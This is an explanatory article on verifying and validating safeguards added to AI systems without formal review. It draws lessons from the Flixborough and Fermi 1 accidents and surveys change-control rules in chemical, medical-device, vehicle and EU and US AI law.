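# Testing and verifying safety measures added to AI systems outside formal review

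## Safeguards outside formal review, and what safety engineering says about them

AI systems usually change after release. Someone may notice that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, or that a driverless taxi misjudges one junction, and add a safeguard. A safeguard is any measure added to an AI system to prevent or limit harm. It can be as small as one sentence of text or as broad as a ban on driving in snow.

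In older industries, an engineer who wants to make a change like that normally has to get it through formal review, which is a documented check by people with authority to reject a design or change before it goes into use. Several things that often pass for review don't meet this definition. A colleague's quick "looks fine" isn't documented, an advisory panel can't reject anything, and a meeting the week after release is too late. Many AI safeguards go live with only one of these or no check at all, even on systems whose original design was checked for months.

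Chemical and nuclear engineers have worked on the same problem for half a century, largely because plants had failed at the point where someone altered or added to them. Two of those accidents, at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, illustrate most of the relevant principles.

### Kinds of safeguard, and how they slip past review

Most of what people add to AI systems falls under one of these headings.

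| Kind | Everyday example | A common way past review |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt (standing text that a language model receives along with the user's message) | A pharmacy's chatbot carries the line "never state a dose" | A support worker types it in after a complaint |
| Classifier or filter (a program that sorts inputs or outputs and blocks some) | A filter stops any outgoing message that contains a card number | The team switches it on overnight, in the middle of an attack |
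| Rule in control software | A warehouse robot halves its speed when a person comes near | An engineer writes it on site to get through a trial, and it stays in the next version |
| Operating restriction | A robotaxi company keeps its cars off a road that floods | A shift manager orders it by phone and sets no end date |
| Human approval | A software agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer, waits for a click before it deletes files | A user writes a personal list of actions that need a click |
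| Isolation | A coding agent runs on a machine with no internet connection | A developer sets it up for private use and colleagues copy it |

Urgency is the most defensible of these routes around formal review, and the hurry is often justified. A well-meant edit by one person is harder to spot. That person has permission to change the prompt and doesn't think of writing a line of English as engineering. Many software teams use tools that block new code until a second person approves it, but the settings page for the prompt may have no such check. When users add their own safeguards, the company that reviewed the original system may never learn of the change.

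An interim measure is a temporary restriction or workaround that people use until a tested remedy is ready, but it can become permanent. People may agree to skip the review because they expect to remove the measure within days. If the remedy is then delayed and the person who remembers the agreement changes jobs, the workaround may still be part of the system a year later.

### Two meanings of "it works"

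Suppose the pharmacy's written requirement for that line in the prompt is that the chatbot must never state a dose. Verification is checking that a safeguard meets its written requirement. Here, a tester could send a few hundred questions about doses and count the answers that contain one. Validation is checking that the requirement is the right one and that the safeguard reduces harm in real use. A chatbot that never states a dose would pass verification but could still fail validation. For example, to avoid stating a dose, it might change the subject when a parent asks whether the number of tablets a child has just swallowed is dangerous.

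Safeguards added without formal review often have no written requirement to verify them against. The person who added the safeguard tries it a few times and sees roughly the behaviour they had in mind.

A safeguard can also make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases in which it fails to act, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it acts anyway. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 messages, of which 20 are dangerous. If it lets through 3 of the 20 and blocks 49 of the 980 harmless ones, its miss rate is 3/20, or 15%, and its false alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%. Making the filter stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate. False alarms matter too, because a blocked message may have been a request for help, and people who get too many false alarms start looking for ways to turn the safeguard off.

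### Flixborough, 1974

The Nypro works at Flixborough made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one section, a chain of six reactors held cyclohexane, a liquid with many of the properties of petrol, at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm² (about eight and a half atmospheres). On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5, and the next morning they saw a crack about six feet long in its shell. Most of what is known about the next nine weeks comes from the Court of Inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975).

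The crack began with a safeguard. Staff had used cooling water on earlier small leaks to dilute the escaping cyclohexane. The water contained nitrates from its treatment, which attacked the steel and cracked it. Management did not know this could happen. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a retrospective for chemical engineers, Mundy asks whether even a proper review of the water spray would have caught the danger. It might have taken both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how such steel corrodes.

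On 28 March the managers met and decided to remove Reactor 5, connect Reactors 4 and 6 with a pipe, and restart. Only one engineer present was seriously worried about restarting without first finding out why Reactor 5 had cracked and inspecting the other five. The rest saw the pipe as routine plumbing, and nobody noticed that the two openings it had to join were at different heights.

Those openings were 28 inches wide, and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that a 20-inch pipe would carry the flow and that a straight pipe would hold the pressure. But the pipe they built had a bend in it, and the only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor.

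The bend mattered because of the bellows, the flexible metal sleeves that joined the pipe to the reactors at each end. Pressure inside a pipe pushes on both ends. In a straight pipe the two pushes line up and cancel, but here one acted higher than the other, so together they tried to turn the pipe. Call the pressure P, the effective area of the bellows A, the offset between the two pushes 2e and the distance between the bellows 2L. The turning moment is then 2PAe, and each bellows has to resist a sideways force of

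F = PAe / L.

At working pressure, PA was about 38 tonnes and F about 2.8 tonnes. Engineers do not expect bellows to carry any sideways force. The manufacturer's guide warned against using two bellows out of line without adequate support for the pipe, but nobody at Nypro consulted it. Scaffold poles supported the pipe from below, but nothing stopped it from moving up or sideways.

HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists no pressure test of the pipe, but the Court's fuller account describes a leak test. Staff pressurised the plant with nitrogen, found a leak, re-welded the pipe, then raised the pressure to 9 kg/cm² and found no more leaks. This showed that gas did not escape at roughly the working pressure, but not how much more pressure the pipe could take. The plant's safety valves would not open until 11 kg/cm², so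 the pipe had to survive at least that. The British Standard called for a strength test at 1.3 times the design pressure, which works out above 11 kg/cm². The Court concluded that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

Investigators later built a replica on the site. Its bellows suddenly deformed at 9.8 kg/cm², not far above the pressure that the real pipe had "passed". That figure is a rough guide, since the replica's bellows were less stiff than average and, once deformed, stayed gas-tight up to 14.6 kg/cm². Still, a distortion that large would have been hard to miss in a strength test.

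The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April, and the bypass pipe worked without trouble for two months. On Saturday 1 June, during another restart, the pipe was exposed to more severe pressure and temperature than before, though the Court judged the conditions no more severe than careful operators would allow. The pipe ruptured, releasing a cloud of cyclohexane vapour that caught fire, and the explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. The HSE summary leaves open the possibility that a fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have caused the rupture. The Court examined that theory at length and rejected it because it required a series of improbable events. Under either explanation, the strength of the bypass had been unknown since it was installed.

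The Court blamed what people had overlooked on the wish to resume production, overwork and a vacancy. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early that year, and nobody remaining on site had both the training to see the problem and the authority to stop the job. The Court did not think that anyone had knowingly put safety at risk.

The central recommendation of the Department of Employment's report was that any modification should be ["designed, constructed, tested and maintained to the same standards as the original plant"]. It also recommended that a competent person inspect and test a pressure system after any significant modification, before the system goes back into use.

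The bypass was meant to restart production, not to improve safety, so its purpose differs from that of an AI safeguard. The way it was tested is much more comparable. Getting sensible answers to five questions in a chat window after adding a line to a prompt is like passing a leak test. It rules out some obvious faults but doesn't show that the safeguard will work under harder conditions.

### Management of change

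To meet the Court's standard, an organisation needs a procedure for assessing, approving and recording modifications, known as management of change. A modification is any change to a system already designed or in service, including a temporary change or one meant to make the system safer. Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, finds the idea in the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, a journal started in the months after the explosion. An article there urged every works to check proposals "however small", and to put minor modifications and changes in operating procedure through the kind of systematic hazard study that some companies already used for new plant. Turney thinks that such a system, together with sound design practice, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. Management of change is now a legal duty in many hazardous industries.

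The modern procedure starts with a written description of the change and marked-up copies of every document it affects. People from several disciplines then assess the risks. Managers whose seniority matches the remaining risk approve the change, and somebody tracks each promised action until it is done. Tracking matters because at Flixborough one engineer had sketched proper supports for the bypass, but they were never built. Mundy also recommends setting a due date for every temporary change and keeping a running count of those that are overdue. A team that maintains a chatbot could do this with a spreadsheet.

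The scope of these reviews has widened over the years to cover changes to computer programs and to the organisation itself, but gaps remain. Turney points out that the decisive organisational change at Flixborough was a resignation, which might not trigger a review even now, and that badly controlled changes continued to cause accidents at British refineries in 1994 and 2001.

### Fermi 1, 1966

At Flixborough the fatal modification had nothing to do with safety. At Fermi 1 it had no other purpose.

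Fermi 1, near Detroit, was a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Fast breeders produce more fuel than they consume. Lochbaum (2016) describes a late change to the reactor's design in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the nuclear industry. When the design was nearly complete, somebody worried that if the core ever melted, metal panels below it might funnel the molten fuel into one spot, where the chain reaction could restart. So the designers added sloping guides to spread the melt out, and covered them with six liners of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point. Each liner was about a millimetre thick, was held on by three screws, and sat directly in the stream of sodium on its way to the core.

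Two of them came loose, and the flow carried one up against the underside of the core. There it blocked about 97% of the coolant to two bundles of fuel, according to later calculations and experiments described in *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013).

Warnings came in June 1966, when the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25% hotter than elsewhere, and in August, when the gap reached 40 to 47%. Staff suspected faulty sensors and moved four fuel elements to see whether the high readings would move with them. On 5 October, with the reactor back in operation, some outlet temperatures were still too high and the control rods were further out than they should have been. Then the radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. Two fuel bundles had partly melted. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work* (Tashimo, 1970) gives the reactor's output at the time as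 about 31 megawatts of heat, or some 15% of the 200 megawatts its licence allowed, though some later retellings give 30% or 50%. Nobody was hurt, and NRC's *Fermi*, the American nuclear regulator's page on the site, records no abnormal release to the environment.

Engineers did not find the object in the bottom of the vessel until September 1967, and did not tentatively identify it as one of the plant's own liners until the following January, according to Costello's *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1968). The reactor restarted three years and nine months after the accident.

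Lochbaum argues that asking at the design stage what would happen if a liner broke loose could have prevented the Fermi 1 accident. He admits that such questions are easier to see in hindsight, but this one takes no special knowledge of reactors. Hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system or a safeguard within it could lead to harm, is meant to raise questions like this. Lochbaum also refers to a review of the change, so the review probably missed the important question, and formal sign-off alone would not have prevented the accident.

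The liners also failed validation. They were installed in case of a complete loss of coolant flow, which engineers later decided could not happen. The plant removed the remaining liners and did not replace them.

It did add other protection: a computer system to detect malfunctions, and guards at the fuel inlets to keep debris from blocking the flow. A reactor safety committee, in a review on file with the NRC, agreed that the guards made the plant safer. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, notes that most later designs instead have holes in the sides of the inlet nozzles, so that a loose sheet of metal can hardly block them. Unlike guards, the holes don't add a part that can itself come off.

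### Principles that carry over

A safety measure is a modification and needs the same scrutiny as any other. People resist this because a change intended to improve safety seems safe. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Nichols and Wildavsky argued that safety does not simply add up, because each new device in a plant interacts with the other parts, sometimes in ways that create new threats. When witnesses proposed automatic cut-off valves and emergency dump tanks for future plants, the Flixborough Court had already replied that in some cases the extra complexity might introduce more danger than it removed. It thought companies would often do more good by spending the money on making the original plant safer.

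Whoever adds a safeguard has to ask what harm the safeguard itself could cause. A safeguard can make a pharmacy's chatbot refuse to discuss an overdose. A rule that makes a warehouse robot brake hard near people might cause it to drop its load on them.

Temporary changes need checking too. The forces on Nypro's bypass pipe did not depend on how long the company meant to keep it. The pipe held for two months, but this was weak evidence that it was strong enough, because the conditions that would break it had not yet occurred. Similarly, a lack of complaints about a filter is weak evidence that it works if nobody has yet sent the kind of message it was meant to stop.

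A safeguard should fail to a safe state, so that the system is left harmless when the safeguard breaks. At Flixborough, an automatic valve controlled the steam that heated the cyclohexane, and it was designed to close on a fault and cut off the heat. During start-up, though, operators opened a manual line around the valve to warm the plant faster, and steam would keep flowing through that line even if the valve closed. In software, a programmer can easily choose the failure state without noticing. If a filter crashes, messages either wait or go out unchecked, depending on how the programmer connected it. Stopping is also not always safe, since a robotaxi that halts whenever its safety software fails may halt on a railway crossing.

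A safeguard is also much less useful if it shares the weaknesses of what it protects. Nypro used nitrogen both to pressurise the plant at start-up and to run the automatic system that flushed the reactors if oxygen built up to a dangerous level. On 1 June a nitrogen shortage disrupted the start-up and weakened this protection, and HSE adds that it would have discouraged operators from venting excess pressure. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause disables several parts at once. Watson and Edwards (1979) reported that it was generally difficult to work out how much such failures undermine safety systems that rely on backups. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argued that regulators' reasoning about backups still predicted their performance in practice imperfectly.

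An instruction in a prompt is among the least independent safeguards, because it relies on the model whose behaviour is the problem to follow it. A user who can talk the model into misbehaving may also be able to talk it out of following the instruction. A second copy of the same model, used to check the first one's answers, may miss the same errors. A block on network access doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, though it can have faults of its own.

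Finally, whoever tests a safeguard should be independent of whoever built it, because even honest builders test for the failures they thought of, most of which they have already dealt with. At Flixborough, according to the Department of Employment report, nobody had overall control of the bypass or checked that the work was right. Independence alone would not have been enough there, however, because a tester also has to know the subject. The senior managers were chemical engineers, and a second chemical engineer might well have approved the pipe as readily as the first.

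### When waiting is the dangerous option

All of this takes time, and delay reduces safety when a known danger is active. If a chatbot is telling people in crisis how to hurt themselves, a two-week review of the filter that would stop it allows two more weeks of harm. Mundy concedes that in chemical plants, an inefficient procedure can hold up safety improvements and drive people to go around it. A company with a very strict review process may therefore end up with more unreviewed safeguards than a company with a moderate one.

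Neither accident is a strong argument against acting quickly in a case like that, because nobody was in danger while the engineers thought. Nypro had already shut the plant down and cooled it, and the Court estimated that a proper inspection would have meant losing several days of production. The Fermi liners guarded against a meltdown that had not happened. Whether to act quickly depends on what the system does during the wait. If its owners can switch it off or restrict it, they gain time for a review but lose service. If they can't, for instance because patients depend on the device, the harm already happening continues during the review, and a rough, untested safeguard may well be better than waiting.

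Software safeguards can also usually be removed quickly, which is a decent argument for reviewing the easily removed ones more lightly. Deleting a line from a prompt takes seconds, whereas the engineers at Fermi 1 had to build a manipulator that reached 40 feet down into the reactor, then rehearse on a mock-up how to pull one loose sheet of metal out through a 14-inch pipe. But a bad line in a prompt can reach every user at once, and deleting it doesn't help those it has already harmed.

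Some plants have a separate procedure for emergencies, with a short check at once and a full assessment at the first opportunity. Mundy accepts this if the short check keeps the core of the normal procedure and competent people are available whenever the plant is running. The check need not be elaborate. When the works engineer left Nypro, the company told its remaining engineers they could call on Mr Hughes, a senior engineer at a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, if they had problems. Nobody consulted him about Reactor 5. He told the Court that, if asked, he would have insisted that the engineers inspect the other reactors and find the cause of the crack before restarting.

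## Rules that require testing before deployment

Most laws that require testing apply to a product or an industrial plant, and they cover a safeguard only when it becomes part of one. For example, a shop can add a new filter to its customer-service chatbot without telling anyone, but a manufacturer that adds much the same filter to software for choosing drug doses may need a regulator's clearance first.

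Some of the most detailed requirements are in voluntary standards, which bind a company only if a contract or regulator requires them or the company has publicly promised to follow them.

### Chemical plants

The American rule closest to what the Flixborough Court recommended is 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It applies to employers whose processes hold more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical, which for flammable liquids is 10,000 pounds.

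Paragraph (l) covers management of change. *Management of Change* (2004), a US Department of Energy handbook, reproduces its core. Employers must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any change, those procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last, and who must authorise it.

The rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve of the same specification, so it covers temporary changes and safety improvements. It would have applied to Nypro's bypass pipe and also to better supports for that pipe.

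AI software is not exempt either. Suppose a machine-learning program sets a reactor's feed rate, and an engineer adds a line of code that caps the rate. The cap changes the plant's technology and probably its operating procedures, so the engineer needs authorisation before switching it on.

Paragraph (l) does not itself require a test. The closest requirement is the pre-startup safety review, in another part of the same rule, in which the employer confirms that the equipment matches its design specification and that staff have been trained. The employer must hold this review when a change is large enough to alter the plant's written safety information. That information includes interlocks and detection systems, so a new safeguard will often require a review. According to Control Global's *Managing Change to Follow OSHA-PSM Standard*, this review is the last step in the change procedure, and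 audits follow every year or every three years.

The employer does all of this checking itself. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, can inspect and fine companies but does not approve changes in advance. A company could therefore comply on paper by installing a cap as designed, without ever testing it at the feed rates where it would take effect.

### Medical devices

Most medical devices of moderate risk reach the American market through a 510(k), an application in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, including changes that improve them.

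The FDA's 2017 guidance on changes to device software advises a new application when a change adds or alters a risk control for a hazard that could cause significant harm. Adding a safeguard against a serious hazard is therefore a reason for more review. However, a change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the device to its cleared specification, usually needs no new application.

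Whether or not device manufacturers file a submission with the FDA, they must review and approve design changes before making them, with verification and validation as appropriate. If they alter devices already in use to reduce a risk to health, they normally have to report the change to the FDA within ten working days.

AI developers found the application rule awkward because they expect to retrain their models repeatedly. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make significant changes to a device without a new submission each time (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA authorises the plan as part of the original marketing application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing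 Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of such a plan. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications, sets out how it will develop, validate and release them, and assesses their impact.

An invented example is a bedside monitor that warns nurses when a patient's blood oxygen is about to drop. On release, it misses 4% of these drops and has a false alarm rate of 10%.

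The company's description of modifications covers one change, which is to retrain the model on new hospital data to reduce false alarms. The patients, sensors and purpose stay the same.

The modification protocol says where the new data will come from and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. It requires a new version to have a false alarm rate below 10% and a miss rate no higher than 4%, both overall and in each age group. It also explains how the company will release the update, tell hospitals about it and withdraw it if necessary.

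The impact assessment compares the benefits with the risks. Fewer false alarms should make nurses less likely to ignore the monitor. But a model trained to raise fewer alarms may fail to raise one for a patient unlike those in the new data, so the protocol includes a separate check for each age group.

A year later the company has a version with a false alarm rate of 6% and a miss rate of 3.5%, within the limit in every age group. It can release this version without asking the FDA again. The next version lowers the false alarm rate to 4% but misses 7% of dangerous drops in patients over 80, so it fails even if its overall miss rate is still under 4%.

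Then nurses complain that the alarm sounds whenever a patient sits up. An engineer writes a rule that silences it for 30 seconds after movement. The rule takes an hour to write and is far simpler than retraining a model, but the plan doesn't mention it. The rule also changes a risk control for a hazard that can kill, so the company would very likely need a new 510(k).

The main limit of these plans for adding safeguards is that manufacturers can only list changes they foresee, while people mostly add them in a hurry because something unforeseen has happened.

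### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 156 applies in countries that approve vehicle types before sale under a 1958 UN agreement, including Japan and the members of the EU. A manufacturer must show the approval authority that it has a working system for managing software updates, and it then receives a certificate that lasts three years. For each update, it must determine whether the change affects anything the authority approved or any other system the vehicle needs to drive safely. It must also record that the update passed verification and validation. If the update affects an approved system, the manufacturer must go back to the authority.

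The regulation covers safeguards added to the driving software because adding them is a software update. It does not always cover operating restrictions, since some can be imposed without changing the software. For example, a shift manager might phone in an order to keep robotaxis off a flooded road.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles or updates before release. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover few of the decisions that driving software makes. However, manufacturers may not knowingly disable safety equipment that a federal standard requires. States can add their own conditions, as California does through permits for driverless cars.

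The main federal control applies after deployment. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge, often with new software, as Waymo has done in several recalls. No general rule requires the manufacturer to prove to NHTSA beforehand that the new software works, though the agency can challenge an inadequate repair later. Not requiring this proof helps when cars on the road have a dangerous fault and the repair is good, but it also means that the company alone decides how thoroughly to test the repair.

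### The EU AI Act: testing before a system goes on the market

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its testing rules to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. Others are standalone systems used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as screening job applicants.

The testing rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on a further extension, because the new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready.

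The testing duties are in Article 9, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints as amended. Under Article 9(6), the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must test the system to find the most suitable risk management measures. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. Article 9(7) allows some testing in real-world conditions. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market or into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand.

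The requirement to set thresholds before testing is useful because it stops providers from quietly changing them to fit the results. For example, if a provider has specified that a filter may miss at most 2% of dangerous requests, a 6% miss rate fails the test. But providers choose their own thresholds. The Act requires them to be "appropriate to the intended purpose" and gives no numbers, and the standards that might supply some are among those running late.

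For most stand-alone systems, the provider also checks its own compliance. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, especially where no harmonised standard exists. AI built into a product goes through that product's usual procedure, which may involve a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to do these assessments.

Robotaxis and industrial robots are largely outside these articles. The Act leaves vehicles to vehicle law, and the July amendment added machinery to the group of products left to their own sector's laws. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, corresponding requirements for the other products in the group, including vehicles, will follow "in due course".

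### Substantial modification

Article 9(8) covers the system as it first goes on sale. For a safeguard that someone adds later, the question is whether it is a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23). A change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements; and
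- it affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

If so, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, and the testing duty returns with it.

The wording "affects" is a problem for safeguards because an improvement affects compliance too. Read literally, it could require a whole new assessment when a filter makes a high-risk system more accurate, though it would be odd if every improvement required one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) surveyed the difficult cases in June, when the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

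In one example, an employer's HR department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score that applicants need to reach the shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr leaves open whether such a change is substantial. The same question applies to changing a safety filter's sensitivity from a settings page.

In another case, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's surgical risk. System C monitors patients after surgery and raises an alarm if they deteriorate, using A's estimate to set its own sensitivity. A's vendor then releases a routine update planned for in its assessment. The update makes A more accurate for elderly patients, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But some patients' scores will change, and C may now be operating outside the range in which its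 own vendor validated it. If A gives a patient a lower score than before, C will raise the alarm later. Article 3(23) doesn't clearly cover this, since each vendor can truthfully report that it made no substantial modification.

Providers can reduce the uncertainty by planning for more changes at the start, much as device makers do in an FDA plan. Schnurr calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice because it determines who has to reassess what later. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in service are explicitly not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

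The person adding the safeguard is often not the provider. Under Article 25, a hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The original provider must supply technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. Transferring the duties is sensible if the hospital has rebuilt half the system, but it may also lead a hospital with a good idea for a filter to contact the vendor instead of adding it.

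Switching the system off doesn't raise these problems. Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, when it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the Act's rules start to apply, it must follow them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The owner of an older system therefore has a reason not to add a safeguard large enough to count as a significant change, because adding it would bring the whole system under the Act.

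### When a safeguard is itself high-risk

An AI-based safeguard can itself also be high-risk, as a "safety component". The European Union amended the definition of this term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, as many AI-based safeguards are. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose.

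Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, a safeguard is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that is covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act and needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Act's separate list of sensitive uses includes AI safety components in the management of critical infrastructure such as electricity, water and road traffic.

An AI classifier that stops an infusion pump when it detects a likely overdose would normally be high-risk. One that keeps a pharmacy's chatbot from discussing doses is also a safety component, on a plain reading, but it is not high-risk because a chatbot is not ordinarily one of the listed kinds of product. A keyword filter written by hand is generally not an AI system, but adding such a filter to a high-risk system could still be a substantial modification of that system.

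The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation two months before the amendment, give more examples, including a vision system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell, an AI system that shuts down equipment when gas builds up, and an AI system that supervises another safety component. The Commission also states that an AI system supplied as a software update or an add-on can be high-risk, so selling a safeguard separately does not exempt it.

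A provider cannot necessarily avoid these rules by calling a safeguard something else. The provider decides the intended purpose through its instructions and sales material, so it could describe a filter as "quality control", but the filter is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The draft counts both misses and false alarms as failures because either can cause harm. For example, an infusion pump that stops for no reason can harm a patient.

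### An EU rule on safeguards that already applies

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that can produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system has another purpose, its provider may not put it on the market when such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it reliably. The provider must also have measures to correct misuse that people observe or report.

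The preamble to the European Union's regulation gives examples of those measures, including refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and restrictions on use. It treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, including when users try foreseeable ways around them. The regulation does not prescribe a test, but a provider would probably need one to demonstrate any of this. Breaking the Act's prohibitions can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500.

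This rule comes closer than Article 9 to regulating the safeguards people add in a hurry, but it covers only one type of harm. A provider that learns of a way around its filter has to fix the filter, but if it uses an untested patch, it may still lack adequate measures.

### Laws on the largest general-purpose models

A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. Developers must evaluate any of these models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and developers must also reduce the risks. The Commission has been able to fine developers under this chapter since 2 August 2026.

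California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, such as the death of more than 50 people in one incident, and how they review, before releasing a model, whether their mitigations are adequate. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played.

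SB 53 sets no pass mark and requires no approval. Each developer defines in its own framework when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, so a change to a filter would rarely trigger one. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace that ban with requirements similar to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Neither state requires developers to show anyone that their safeguards are sufficient before releasing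 a model.

### The EU code of practice and developers' own frameworks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused. Signatories promise safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure. They also promise to assess whether those safeguards work as planned, how people might get around them and whether they are likely to become less effective. They report the results to the Commission's AI Office and update the report if something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable.

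Signatories also have to decide who does the checking. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. A company that follows this division should have someone other than a risk's owner assess how well the company manages that risk.

Developers' own frameworks go further in places. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities, for instance in biology. An internal advisory group reviews a report on those safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body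 reviews the safety case before general release.

These procedures can count as formal review, since somebody has the authority to refuse. However, the people with that authority run the company that would lose money by waiting, and they can rewrite the framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. SB 53 lets California enforce a company's current framework, but the company can still publish a weaker one if it explains the change.

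The frameworks mostly cover the full set of safeguards around a model at release. They are much less useful for judging a single filter that an engineer tightens six months later.

### Standards for industrial safety systems

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a furnace when it overheats. It is voluntary, though many industries have their own versions of it and regulators often treat it as good practice. It covers changes to these systems in far more detail than most of the laws do.

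A modification starts with an authorised request that sets out the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Engineers then carry out an impact analysis to work out what the change could do to every safety function, including those they do not intend to alter. If it could affect any of them, the team returns to the earliest affected phase of the safety life cycle and repeats every later phase as far as the analysis shows is necessary. The safety life cycle is the standard's sequence of steps from hazard analysis through design and testing to operation.

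For example, to correct a typing error in an alarm message, the team might only need to go back to coding. A new rule that shuts the furnace down earlier changes what the safety system is supposed to do, so the team goes back to the requirements, and perhaps to the hazard analysis to check whether an early shutdown is dangerous.

The amount of testing depends on the safety integrity level. At level 1, a function that is rarely needed must fail on fewer than 1 in 10 of the occasions when it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to fewer than 1 in 10,000 at level 4. These limits are close to maximum miss rates, although engineers estimate much of a function's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. The assessor must also be more independent at higher levels, from a separate person at level 1 to a separate organisation at level 4.

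The standard fits AI badly because it relies on engineers being able to specify what software should do and trace each requirement through the code, and a trained model has no code in which to trace those requirements. The 2010 edition mentions AI mainly to advise against using it to correct faults in software at level 2 and above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods, but no known set of methods is enough for the third. The document is a technical report that offers guidance and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a system against it. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements but is still in draft.

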